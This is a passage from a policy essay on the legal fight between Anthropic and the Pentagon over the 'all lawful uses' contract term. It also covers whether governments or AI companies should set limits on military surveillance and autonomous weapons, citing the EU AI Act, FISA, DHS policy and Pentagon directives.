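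Katsas found no connection between the speech and the designation. The Pentagon had never retaliated during Anthropic's years of campaigning for AI safety, and it kept seeking a deal after the company published articles calling for limits. In his view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

Both courts relied on the fact that the Pentagon kept negotiating, but they drew opposite conclusions from it. Katsas thought it showed that the Pentagon did not mind what Anthropic said. Lin took it as a sign that officials did not believe their own warnings of sabotage and would have made a deal after publicly punishing the company.

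Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February also supports both views. He offered to spare Anthropic if it signed, which suggests that the refusal was the trigger. Signing would not make a potential saboteur trustworthy, so the offer is hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage. The evidence of retaliation is strongest for the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to replace a supplier. It is weaker for the section 4713 designation, since a customer may well want to remove a product whose terms it rejects. Yet Lin found that the section 3252 designation, which Hegseth made on the same day after the same dispute, was retaliatory too, and the rulings are hard to reconcile on that point.

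Lin and Katsas also disagreed about timing. Lin held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to reply before the government acted. She cited D.C. Circuit decisions that required advance notice even for a company accused of links to China's military and for groups accused of terrorism, unless the government could show an urgent need to act. Katsas held that prompt notice afterwards was enough because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to move quickly.

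### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had expanded a law about hostile foreign actors so that it could apply to every government contractor, excused Hegseth for skipping the statute's notice procedures, issued a due process ruling that conflicted with the court's own precedents, and ignored direct evidence of retaliation. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who urged the full court to take the case, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

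The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with a reading of "manipulate" that covers so many suppliers. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose a rehearing.

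Lin's ruling may not be final either. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government's appeal of her March order is on hold until the D.C. Circuit case ends.

### OpenAI's deal and the terms for other suppliers

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported safeguards as "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so, since his company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer.

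The Pentagon could weaken OpenAI's reported limit on autonomous weapons by rewriting its own policy, whereas Anthropic's limit would have stayed in force. OpenAI's published principles on surveillance also do not rule out monitoring that the government has authorised and constrained, as a ban on mass surveillance itself would.

This difference is the main effect of an "all lawful uses" clause. A supplier that accepts the clause can still write safety language into its contract, but that language repeats limits the government already has and can change. Hegseth's January memo applies to every Pentagon contract for AI services, so any later supplier has to negotiate from the same starting point.

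Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Several technology trade associations also filed briefs. The briefs gave the judges more arguments but didn't stop OpenAI and Google from selling to the Pentagon.

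### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract dropped Claude for a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence.

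These forecasts were the company's own, although the government offered no evidence against them. They also assumed that every measure would take effect, but Lin's order of 26 March halted most of those measures. In September Anthropic still said that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation before a planned share offering, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the harm to its reputation, noting that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

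Anthropic's rising valuation shows that it could afford to refuse. It does not rule out damage from the designation, because investors may have been responding to growth elsewhere. A smaller company that depended on the Pentagon for most of its income would face the same penalties with less money for lawyers, and might have to give in before a judge ruled.

### Did the Pentagon lose the capability?

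The Pentagon never faced a sudden loss of Claude. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and the company had offered to help with the handover. Anthropic could not have switched off the models already in use. The chief information officer allowed 180 days for removing them, which would have ended at the start of September. By then the Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI, though the court papers contain no comparison of how well the replacement works.

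The wider government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and briefed officials across several agencies. Amodei discussed collaboration with senior White House officials on 17 April. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos. The government did not explain to her why it would deploy a model from a supplier it considered an intolerable risk.

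There is also no evidence that the refusal prevented any act of surveillance or any use of an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon said it planned to use Claude for neither, and another developer was ready to sell on looser terms. As with Microsoft and the Israeli unit, the refusal ended one company's involvement without clearly stopping the activity the company objected to. The refusal did force the government to defend its demands in court, which made public emails, draft terms and internal memos that would normally stay secret.

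### The next supplier that says no

Both courts accept that the Pentagon may stop buying from a company whose terms it rejects. Under Lin's ruling, the secretary can't also order contractors to boycott the company altogether, or use section 3252 against it merely for openly insisting on its terms. But while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, he can use section 4713 against a supplier in much the same position. He doesn't have to show that the supplier has a hostile motive, and if he can justify the urgency, he can act first and give notice afterwards.

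A supplier must also decide whether to refuse in public. The D.C. Circuit found that speech did not cause the government's action in this case, so a company with better evidence of motive might still win there. Only a company that refuses publicly can claim that it was punished for its speech, but officials may then cite its statements as proof that they can't trust it, as Michael did.

The ruling may also influence how developers build safeguards. Katsas treated the ability to train restrictions into a model as the source of the risk, so a developer that wants to keep Pentagon business has a reason to put its limits only in the contract. It would then lose trained refusals, which still work on classified networks where the developer can't see a breach of contract.

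Other contractors have to decide how far to distance themselves from Anthropic. The remaining ban applies to products they use in performing a federal contract, and National Law Review notes that nobody is sure whether this includes, for example, a payroll or accounting tool that runs on Claude. Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe, voluntarily doing part of what Hegseth had no legal power to order in February.

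## Are governments better placed than companies to set the limits?

Many people who objected to the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic still thought that a private company should not decide how a democracy uses its army and intelligence services. The case for leaving that decision to the government is that governments have a democratic mandate, can bind every supplier at once, can punish violations, and can weigh security against liberty for the whole public. These claims are much stronger for a legislature that passes a law in public than for a defence secretary who insists on a contract term.

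### The democratic mandate

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, called Anthropic's position undemocratic while the talks were still going on. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, and that no company should add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". He did want guardrails tuned for military work.

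In a post reproduced in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, argues that even a simple ban raises questions, such as what counts as an autonomous weapon or whether protecting an asset during an offensive is defensive. He wants these questions answered by people whom voters can remove from office.

Luckey is right that a supplier's limits need interpreting, but so does the word "lawful", and under an "all lawful uses" clause the executive alone interprets it.

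Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for government oversight of AI, replies that Luckey uses "believe in democracy" to mean both elected control of the military and a duty on private citizens to do whatever the government asks, which Wiblin associates with China and North Korea. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans preferred letting AI companies limit how the military uses their products over giving the military unrestricted use, by nearly two to one. The poll is some evidence against the idea that the public wanted the limits removed, though it can't replace an election and many respondents had probably given the question little thought.

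### Ben Thompson's argument from power

Ben Thompson, the technology analyst who writes Stratechery, agrees with Luckey but bases his case on power. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. He argues that if a private company built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have a strong incentive to destroy it, and that a company whose AI becomes that powerful should expect the same. He sees only two possible outcomes for Anthropic. Either it accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

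Thompson endorses something milder than he predicts. He doesn't want Anthropic destroyed, and he calls the supply-chain designation an extreme measure. He also admits to "tremendous discomfort" about AI surveillance, because many supposed safeguards were just the effort that spying used to take. He favors new laws and stronger accountable oversight. He wants an elected president and Congress to hold this power, and thinks people who demand that an unelected company executive hold it are on the road to a more despotic future.

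Wiblin objects that Thompson infers what everyone else should accept from what powerful states tend to do. He also doubts that this tendency explains the dispute. A government that feared private superweapons would have dealt with the whole industry and asked Congress for new powers, but the Pentagon punished one company and signed looser terms with its rivals.

The argument from power also gives no reason to prefer a lawful government to an unlawful one, since a president who ignores Congress may command the same soldiers. Thompson needs the democratic argument to distinguish the two. His own argument is better as a warning to developers that they may not be able to refuse governments for long if their technology becomes decisive in war.

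### Veto and control

Thompson describes Anthropic as insisting on "controlling the U.S. military", but the company's two limits gave it only a veto over the use of its own product. That veto could stop the government from using Anthropic's model for mass surveillance, but not from carrying out mass surveillance by other means. Anthropic had no say in what other suppliers' systems would do. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*.

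A company's veto comes close to control when it is the only supplier. According to *Is Claude Too Woke For War?* (Uren, 2026), Claude was the only model the Pentagon had approved for classified work in late February. Fortune (2026) reports that after the Venezuela raid, Anthropic asked Palantir, the data-analysis company through which the military used Claude, whether the operation had involved Claude. Anthropic called the question routine. Michael said on a podcast that it made him wonder what would happen if the software failed or refused a task during the next such raid and left troops at risk. His alarm at depending on one supplier was reasonable, even though Anthropic could not switch off a model it had delivered. But the solution is a second supplier, and the Pentagon soon had one.

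The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) makes a comparison that favours the Pentagon in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, arguing that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose the jet's missions. Daniel Castro (2026) points out in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* that contractors in aerospace and cybersecurity routinely set safety standards, testing requirements and operating limits for what they sell. Castro works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations.

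Each comparison fits one of Anthropic's limits better than the other. The company's main reason for the weapons limit was that Claude was not reliable enough, which is like a jet manufacturer stating the jet's maximum speed. Its argument for the surveillance limit was that the law had not caught up with AI. That is a judgement about public policy, and the case for leaving it to elected representatives is much stronger.

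### Congress or the Pentagon?

Rozenshtein and Castro both want Congress to set the limits, which is different from saying that Anthropic should have deferred to Hegseth. Rozenshtein thinks the military should be in charge of its tools and that companies may choose their customers, so the parties could simply have parted ways. He objects that a defence secretary and a chief executive were haggling over rules that ought to bind them both. Castro calls the dispute a procurement disagreement in which either side may walk away, but he considers AI too consequential to leave to either corporate policy or executive discretion alone.

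The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also argues that Congress should decide these questions, rather than officials or the courts. It cites Judge Lin, who wrote in her March order that disputes over surveillance, autonomous weapons and the extent of "all lawful uses" were not for her court to decide in that case.

Michael's argument seems to support the same conclusion, since he appealed to what Congress had passed. He said the country had "a robust set of laws about surveillance" and that the Pentagon had regulated autonomy for years. But the Pentagon wrote the rules on autonomous weapons and can rewrite them, as Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* points out. Under the surveillance laws, agencies can still buy from commercial brokers personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. Congress had not settled either of the questions on which Anthropic and the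 Pentagon disagreed.

In June 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin's office described provisions in a Senate draft of the annual defence bill as the "first-ever guardrails" on the defence department's use of AI (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026)). That was a slight exaggeration, because Cato notes that an earlier defence act included language on human control over nuclear launch decisions. The 2026 act, according to the Institute for Law & AI, created a steering committee and required a framework for assessing models, which are procedures rather than limits on use.

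The Senate draft would go further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require that human operators can supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it down, and that the weapon keeps records of how it selected its targets. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Most of this text came from a bill by two Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, so the parties can agree on limits. But in mid-November Congress had still not agreed on a final defence bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

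### Secret interpretations of "lawful"

Even where Congress has passed a law, the executive may interpret it in ways that nobody outside can check. Ashley Gorski, Patrick Toomey and other lawyers set out the evidence in a court brief supporting Anthropic. It is attached to the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) from the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which both campaign for civil liberties.

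Their main example is StellarWind, the warrantless surveillance programme for which Congress later gave the telephone companies immunity. Lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive on what the law allows, wrote secret memos declaring the programme lawful, and did the same for the CIA's torture of prisoners. The public saw the memos only years later, and independent lawyers then widely rejected their reasoning.

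In another case, Congress allowed the government to demand business records "relevant" to foreign-intelligence investigations. Officials secretly decided that the word covered nearly all domestic call records, because a small fraction might later prove useful. The National Security Agency collected those records for nearly a decade. Congressman James Sensenbrenner, one of the law's main drafters, protested that this went far beyond what an ordinary subpoena would permit.

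Gorski and Toomey also explain why courts seldom correct such readings. People who sue generally have to show that the programme affected them, which they can hardly do when its details are classified. Even if they find enough public evidence, the government can invoke state secrets. Prosecutors sometimes don't tell defendants that surveillance produced the evidence against them, and agents have built a separate trail of evidence to hide where a case began.

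The brief is advocacy, and past abuses don't prove that the Pentagon planned to use Claude this way. But the abuses weaken the argument from democratic mandate, since voters can't approve or reject an interpretation they have never seen. They also support Rozenshtein's distinction between Congress and the executive, because Congress eventually ended the bulk collection of phone records.

### Binding every supplier

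A statute would hold every supplier to the same limits. Rozenshtein argues that it would also remain in force after a change of supplier or president. He suggests that Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the Pentagon must disclose about their use.

The executive can bind suppliers too, as US controls on chip exports show. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address a loophole that let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later, the department added seven South-East Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to them. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that had allegedly helped supply restricted chips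 to China. A chip maker can refuse to sell to Megaspeed, but it can't stop its competitors from selling to it.

A government that can bar all companies from selling to a market can also lift the ban. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments to China. Chips and models are different goods, but Anthropic's own rules would have excluded both customers.

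Hegseth's January memo also bound every supplier, but it did so to remove limits.

### Punishment

A developer's strongest penalty against a customer is usually to stop serving it. A government can fine and prosecute, and it can ruin a supplier by barring others from dealing with it. Whether these powers deter authoritarian misuse depends on whom officials choose to punish.

Lau and colleagues, citing *The New York Times*, report that Nvidia's lawyers contacted Commerce Department agents who had spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A spokesman said that Commerce had followed proper procedure, and the order of events doesn't prove that Nvidia influenced it. House Democrats have since begun investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the commerce secretary's family affected his decisions. A regulator can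 show that industry hasn't captured it only if investigators it doesn't control can examine its conduct.

In Anthropic's case, the government penalized a supplier that wanted stricter limits than the government did. In October, seventeen former national-security officials who served under presidents of both parties urged the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their warning that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that "falls out of favor". They also feared that developers would stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

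### Weighing security against liberty

A government can hear from soldiers, intelligence officers and citizens who fear surveillance, and it has to answer for allowing too much or too little. A developer mostly notices the harm its product does and may undervalue the harm of not having it. Michael gave the example of a drone swarm approaching a base too fast for people to react. Rozenshtein adds that AI analysis of public information might reveal real threats, and that autonomous weapons might sometimes reduce casualties. Reasonable people disagree about such trade-offs, and he thinks Congress should settle them.

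Officials can't weigh the risks well if they don't understand the technology. Amodei claimed an advantage here in an interview quoted by Pirate Wires, saying that for now "we are the ones who see this technology on the front line". He is probably right about how often Claude makes mistakes, but he can't work out from a model's error rate how much surveillance a society should accept. Governments could close part of the knowledge gap by hiring experts and testing systems themselves. The Senate draft would give much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

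Uren thinks even a well-informed Congress could write only some of the limits into law, because training methods and military uses change quickly, and a model that replaces a human decision-maker would need something like the values the army teaches its soldiers. He wants a few hard rules, together with transparency and continuing oversight of both the Pentagon and the companies.

Congress has also weighed the two sides unevenly. Elected representatives can weigh them on behalf of the whole public, but nothing makes them do so. The Senate draft is detailed about weapons but less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) notes that the House passed a bill in 2024 to stop the government buying personal data, but the Senate blocked it. EFF also cites a survey in which 71 per cent of American adults were concerned about how the government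 uses their data.

### Which misuser is the government meant to stop?

The case for governments depends heavily on who might misuse AI.

| Claim for governments | Against a foreign autocracy | Against a company seeking power | Against the country's own executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic mandate | Strong at home, but the victims abroad have no vote | Strong, since nobody elected the company's leaders | Weak for the executive; the legislature has a mandate of its own |
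| Binding every supplier | Strong for chips and hosted models, weak for open-weight models | Strong if the law covers models the company has not released | Dangerous, since the executive can force its own terms on all suppliers |
| Punishment | Reaches suppliers more easily than the regime | Strong unless the company has captured the regulator | Can fall on suppliers that refuse |
| Weighing security and liberty | Good information, but trade may count for more than foreigners' rights | Fairly impartial unless the state depends on the company | The executive judges its own conduct |

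When the threat is a foreign autocracy, much of a government's advantage over companies comes from what it knows. *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, which an ordinary supplier would struggle to find out. But the US government's motive to act is weak, because the people an autocracy watches or jails are not American voters, while chip companies have a lot of influence in Washington.

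Thompson's fear of an independent power structure applies best to a developer whose own leaders want power. Legislators can summon witnesses and prosecutors can bring charges even when a chief executive controls the board. That protection weakens if the president and the company become allies. When Huang resigned in November 2026 over a personal scandal, President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to bring him back, and within days it did. This suggests how much a president may value the head of a company his administration regulates, though it is not evidence that Huang wanted power over anyone.

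The executive's electoral mandate does little to reassure if the executive itself might misuse AI, since South Korean voters had also elected Yoon. The Assembly, a different part of the state, stopped him by voting to end martial law. In the United States, that role would fall to Congress, which can't count on the executive to obey it. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, published in War on the Rocks, says the Trump administration has denied that Congress may limit its power and has sometimes refused outright to follow Congress's directions on defence. Congress can respond by withholding money, holding investigations or impeaching officials. According to the article, few Republican members wanted to do so because they feared that the president would support their primary rivals.

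In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and they are preparing investigations into AI companies, chip exports and government surveillance. The president's own party had controlled Congress for the previous two years. How well Congress checks the executive therefore depends partly on which party controls it.

### Refusal while legislatures are silent

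When Congress has not limited how the government uses AI, a company's refusal may be the only limit. Amodei defended his refusal on those grounds, and EFF quotes him as saying that "it is Congress's job" to deal with issues like the government's bulk purchases of data on Americans. Refusing an open-ended clause leaves legislators free to decide later, whereas accepting one lets the executive establish a practice before they vote. Wiblin adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits as a check on a less scrupulous successor.

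This defence works only until the law addresses the use in question. If Congress openly debated a use and authorised it, a developer could still decline to take part, but it could no longer justify its refusal as a temporary measure until the legislature had considered the question. A refusal is also easier to defend as temporary if the company states it publicly, keeps it narrow and helps the customer move to another supplier, as Anthropic offered to do.

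The public risks becoming dependent on the judgement of a few executives. EFF welcomes chief executives who do the right thing but says rights cannot sustainably or reliably depend on them. Castro warns that officials will treat guardrails as negotiable if contract pressure can remove them, and that some companies may weaken their safeguards to stay eligible for contracts.

An executive may also draw the line in the wrong place. Gorski and Toomey note that, according to press reports, Anthropic did not object to the use of its models on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That information may include messages between Americans and foreigners whom the government is watching. Even lawyers who supported the company in court thought this raised important questions about what it meant by mass domestic surveillance, and the people whose messages may have been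 collected had no vote on that definition.

Other executives will have different convictions from Amodei's. Rozenshtein imagines a future administration whose supplier, Elon Musk's xAI, refuses to let its models support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Its leaders would be using the same veto that Amodei used. Rozenshtein thinks a president should be able to switch suppliers in that case, and many people who applauded Anthropic would probably agree.

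## Do existing laws limit the state's own use of AI?

Rozenshtein thinks a president should be able to replace any supplier that refuses to cooperate. If presidents can do that, the limits on what the government does with AI have to come from law. Europe has banned several uses that an authoritarian government would want, but exempts armies and intelligence services. The United States relies on surveillance statutes that Congress wrote before modern AI, and on newer AI rules that the executive wrote for itself and can withdraw. China regulates AI companies strictly and requires them to help with censorship.

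### What the EU AI Act bans

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, is the most detailed attempt to prohibit repressive uses of AI. Article 5 lists banned practices, and the original bans have applied to public authorities as well as companies since February 2025.

The EU AI Act restricts social scoring, the rating of people over time on their behaviour or personal traits. It bans the practice if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. A city that used AI to rank residents by their online posts and then moved its critics down the housing list would break this rule. The ban normally doesn't cover credit scores based on loan repayments.

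Article 5 also forbids building or enlarging a facial-recognition database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. Police can't identify a protester by face without a database that includes that face, so the ban limits the images available for surveillance. It does not affect the passport and identity-card photographs that states already hold.

Another clause bans software that uses a person's face or body to deduce race, religion or political opinions. A tool made to flag members of an ethnic minority seems to be the kind of software legislators meant to ban. But the clause has an exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement, and a police force could argue that the exception covers its tool.

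Live facial recognition was the most contested subject. The Act bars police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat, and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each country must first pass its own law to permit these uses, and police then need approval from a court or an independent authority each time. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the results if it is refused.

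The EU AI Act's protection for protesters depends on when the police do the matching. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, in a law aimed at the Budapest Pride march. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, far below the four-year threshold, so scanning the crowd live would break the Act. But the Act treats running recorded footage through the same software days later as a high-risk use, which police may carry out under conditions. The prospect of being identified later may also deter people from marching.

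Penalties are also weaker for governments than for companies. A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether, and by how much, its own public authorities can be fined. The European Commission can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice without that government's consent, but the process is slow.

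### The exemption for national security

Article 2(3) exempts an AI system from the EU AI Act if its supplier or user intends it exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption covers private contractors as well as state agencies, so it applies to a company that analyses messages for an intelligence service. If police later use the same system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use.

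The exemption follows from the EU's treaties, which leave national security to each member state. Governments would probably not have accepted a law that let the EU inspect their intelligence services, so the realistic alternative may have been no ban at all. Still, a government that wants to watch its opponents has a strong incentive to call them a threat to national security, and the government itself is usually the first to decide whether they are one.

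Other laws still apply to uses of AI that the AI Act exempts on national security grounds. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that member states can't escape EU privacy law merely by invoking national security when they order phone companies to keep customers' data. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy because it lacked adequate safeguards. These courts can rule against an intelligence service, but they judge a surveillance programme years after it begins, and only if somebody finds out about it. Without the exemption, the AI Act's bans would apply before a programme began.

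The AI Act's exemption for defence and national security could cover both of the uses that Anthropic restricted. If Anthropic had been in the same dispute with a European defence ministry, the Act would not have settled whether the ministry could use Claude in autonomous weapons. The Act's bans on surveillance would have applied only if the ministry's purpose went beyond defence and national security.

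### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 5 of the treaty comes closer than the AI Act to naming authoritarian misuse. It requires governments to ensure that AI is not used to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. An autocrat who used AI to bypass a court would breach that duty even if the method were not on any list of banned practices.

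The convention is also much vaguer. It sets goals for governments and lets them decide how to meet them. It covers public authorities and the private companies that act for them, but each country can choose how to deal with the rest of the private sector.

The convention's exemptions are nearly as wide as the EU's. It does not cover national defence. Governments also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national-security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. That condition improves on the AI Act's wording, because a government that used its intelligence service against an opposition party could not claim to be respecting democratic institutions. But the convention creates no new court to hear such a complaint. Instead, the countries that join are to report to one another at regular conferences.

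The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed the convention on the first day, and non-European countries can join. Signing alone does not oblige a government to carry out the treaty, which takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. No signatory ratified it in the first year.

### American surveillance law and the data market

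The United States has no general statute on AI in government comparable to Article 5, but several older rules cover what an agency might do with AI. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 generally requires a special court's approval before the government wiretaps someone inside the country to gather foreign intelligence. A president can't repeal either, although StellarWind showed that an administration can secretly adopt legal interpretations that evade them.

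Executive orders also limit the intelligence agencies. The best known, Executive Order 12333 of 1981, restricts when the agencies may collect information about Americans. It binds them, but a president can amend it without Congress.

Constitutional and statutory limits both deal poorly with data the government buys. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of a phone's movements from the phone company. Data brokers sell similar records collected from apps. A 1986 statute restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but it doesn't cover most brokers, and agencies have argued that buying what any company could buy is not a search. A 2024 bill to close this gap died in the Senate.

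AI makes such purchases more dangerous because it lets an agency combine location records, addresses and posts for large numbers of people at once. In September 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people and pick out possible crime and fraud in advance, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. ICE's parent department, Homeland Security, had worked on the system since at least 2020 with CACI, the contractor that former detainees in Iraq sued. The contract shows that an agency with powers of arrest can acquire the means to watch a population without Congress voting on it, though it is not evidence that ICE is pursuing political opponents.

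### A ban with a waiver

ICE is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose AI policy comes close to banning mass surveillance. It prohibits improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals". DHS kept this prohibition, with minimal changes, in a revision that took effect in September 2026. ICE says the policy applies to its use of AI, and that it will check any AI in the Thomson Reuters contract against the policy.

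The revision also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on certain uses. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* explains that the officer must consult relevant officials, record the reasons and stay within existing law, regulation and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that waivers never expire and require neither independent review by the department's privacy or civil rights offices nor notice to Congress or the public.

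A waiver can be sensible, for example when an agency needs to track thousands of phones after an earthquake. Europe's exceptions for live facial recognition exist for similar reasons. But European police must get approval from a judge or an independent authority, whereas at DHS a department official decides, possibly without anyone outside the department learning of it.

The department kept its rule against relying solely on AI output to arrest or search people, impose civil penalties or refuse benefits. An officer must have some other basis for acting, though the rule can't ensure that the officer considers it carefully. The same waiver power seems to cover this rule. The revision also changes when human oversight is compulsory. It now applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services.

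### The Pentagon's rules on weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was last updated in 2023. It requires a review of new systems and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Arms Control Association notes that it has never clearly defined that phrase. The vagueness lets commanders adapt the standard to different weapons, from missile defences to drones, but it also makes a breach hard to prove.

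The executive can change or withdraw a directive whenever it wants. On 5 June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. He did not need Congress's permission for either. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a Senate attempt to write the earlier version of the directive into law, which would have limited how far he could change it.

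The Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI are weaker still. Its 2021 memo sets out six tenets for building AI that stress oversight, testing and real-time monitoring. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a study of how projects followed the tenets. Alissa Czyz, the study's director, said that the document is "a memo" and not a department instruction, though the Pentagon had signalled that its offices should carry it out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results.

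The GAO surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300 at the Pentagon. The ten projects included systems that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.

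A sample of ten projects is too small to give a reliable rate for 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage, when requirements may still change. The study's finding on staff is firmer because it doesn't rest on a sample. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the office that helps teach the guidelines, and by February 2026 it had filled three. The GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon accepted two recommendations, to fix the shortage and to clarify the duties and meeting schedules of its oversight body, but had not carried out either by 22 October. Hegseth said in January that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

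Even full compliance with the tenets would give little protection against a coup, since they are mostly meant to ensure that a system works as its commanders expect. Monitoring would help if the records reached someone the commanders didn't control.

| US rule | Form | Who can change or lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonable searches | Constitution | Only a constitutional amendment, though courts interpret it |
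| Court approval for foreign-intelligence wiretaps | Statute (FISA) | Congress |
| Restrictions on intelligence agencies | Executive order | The president |
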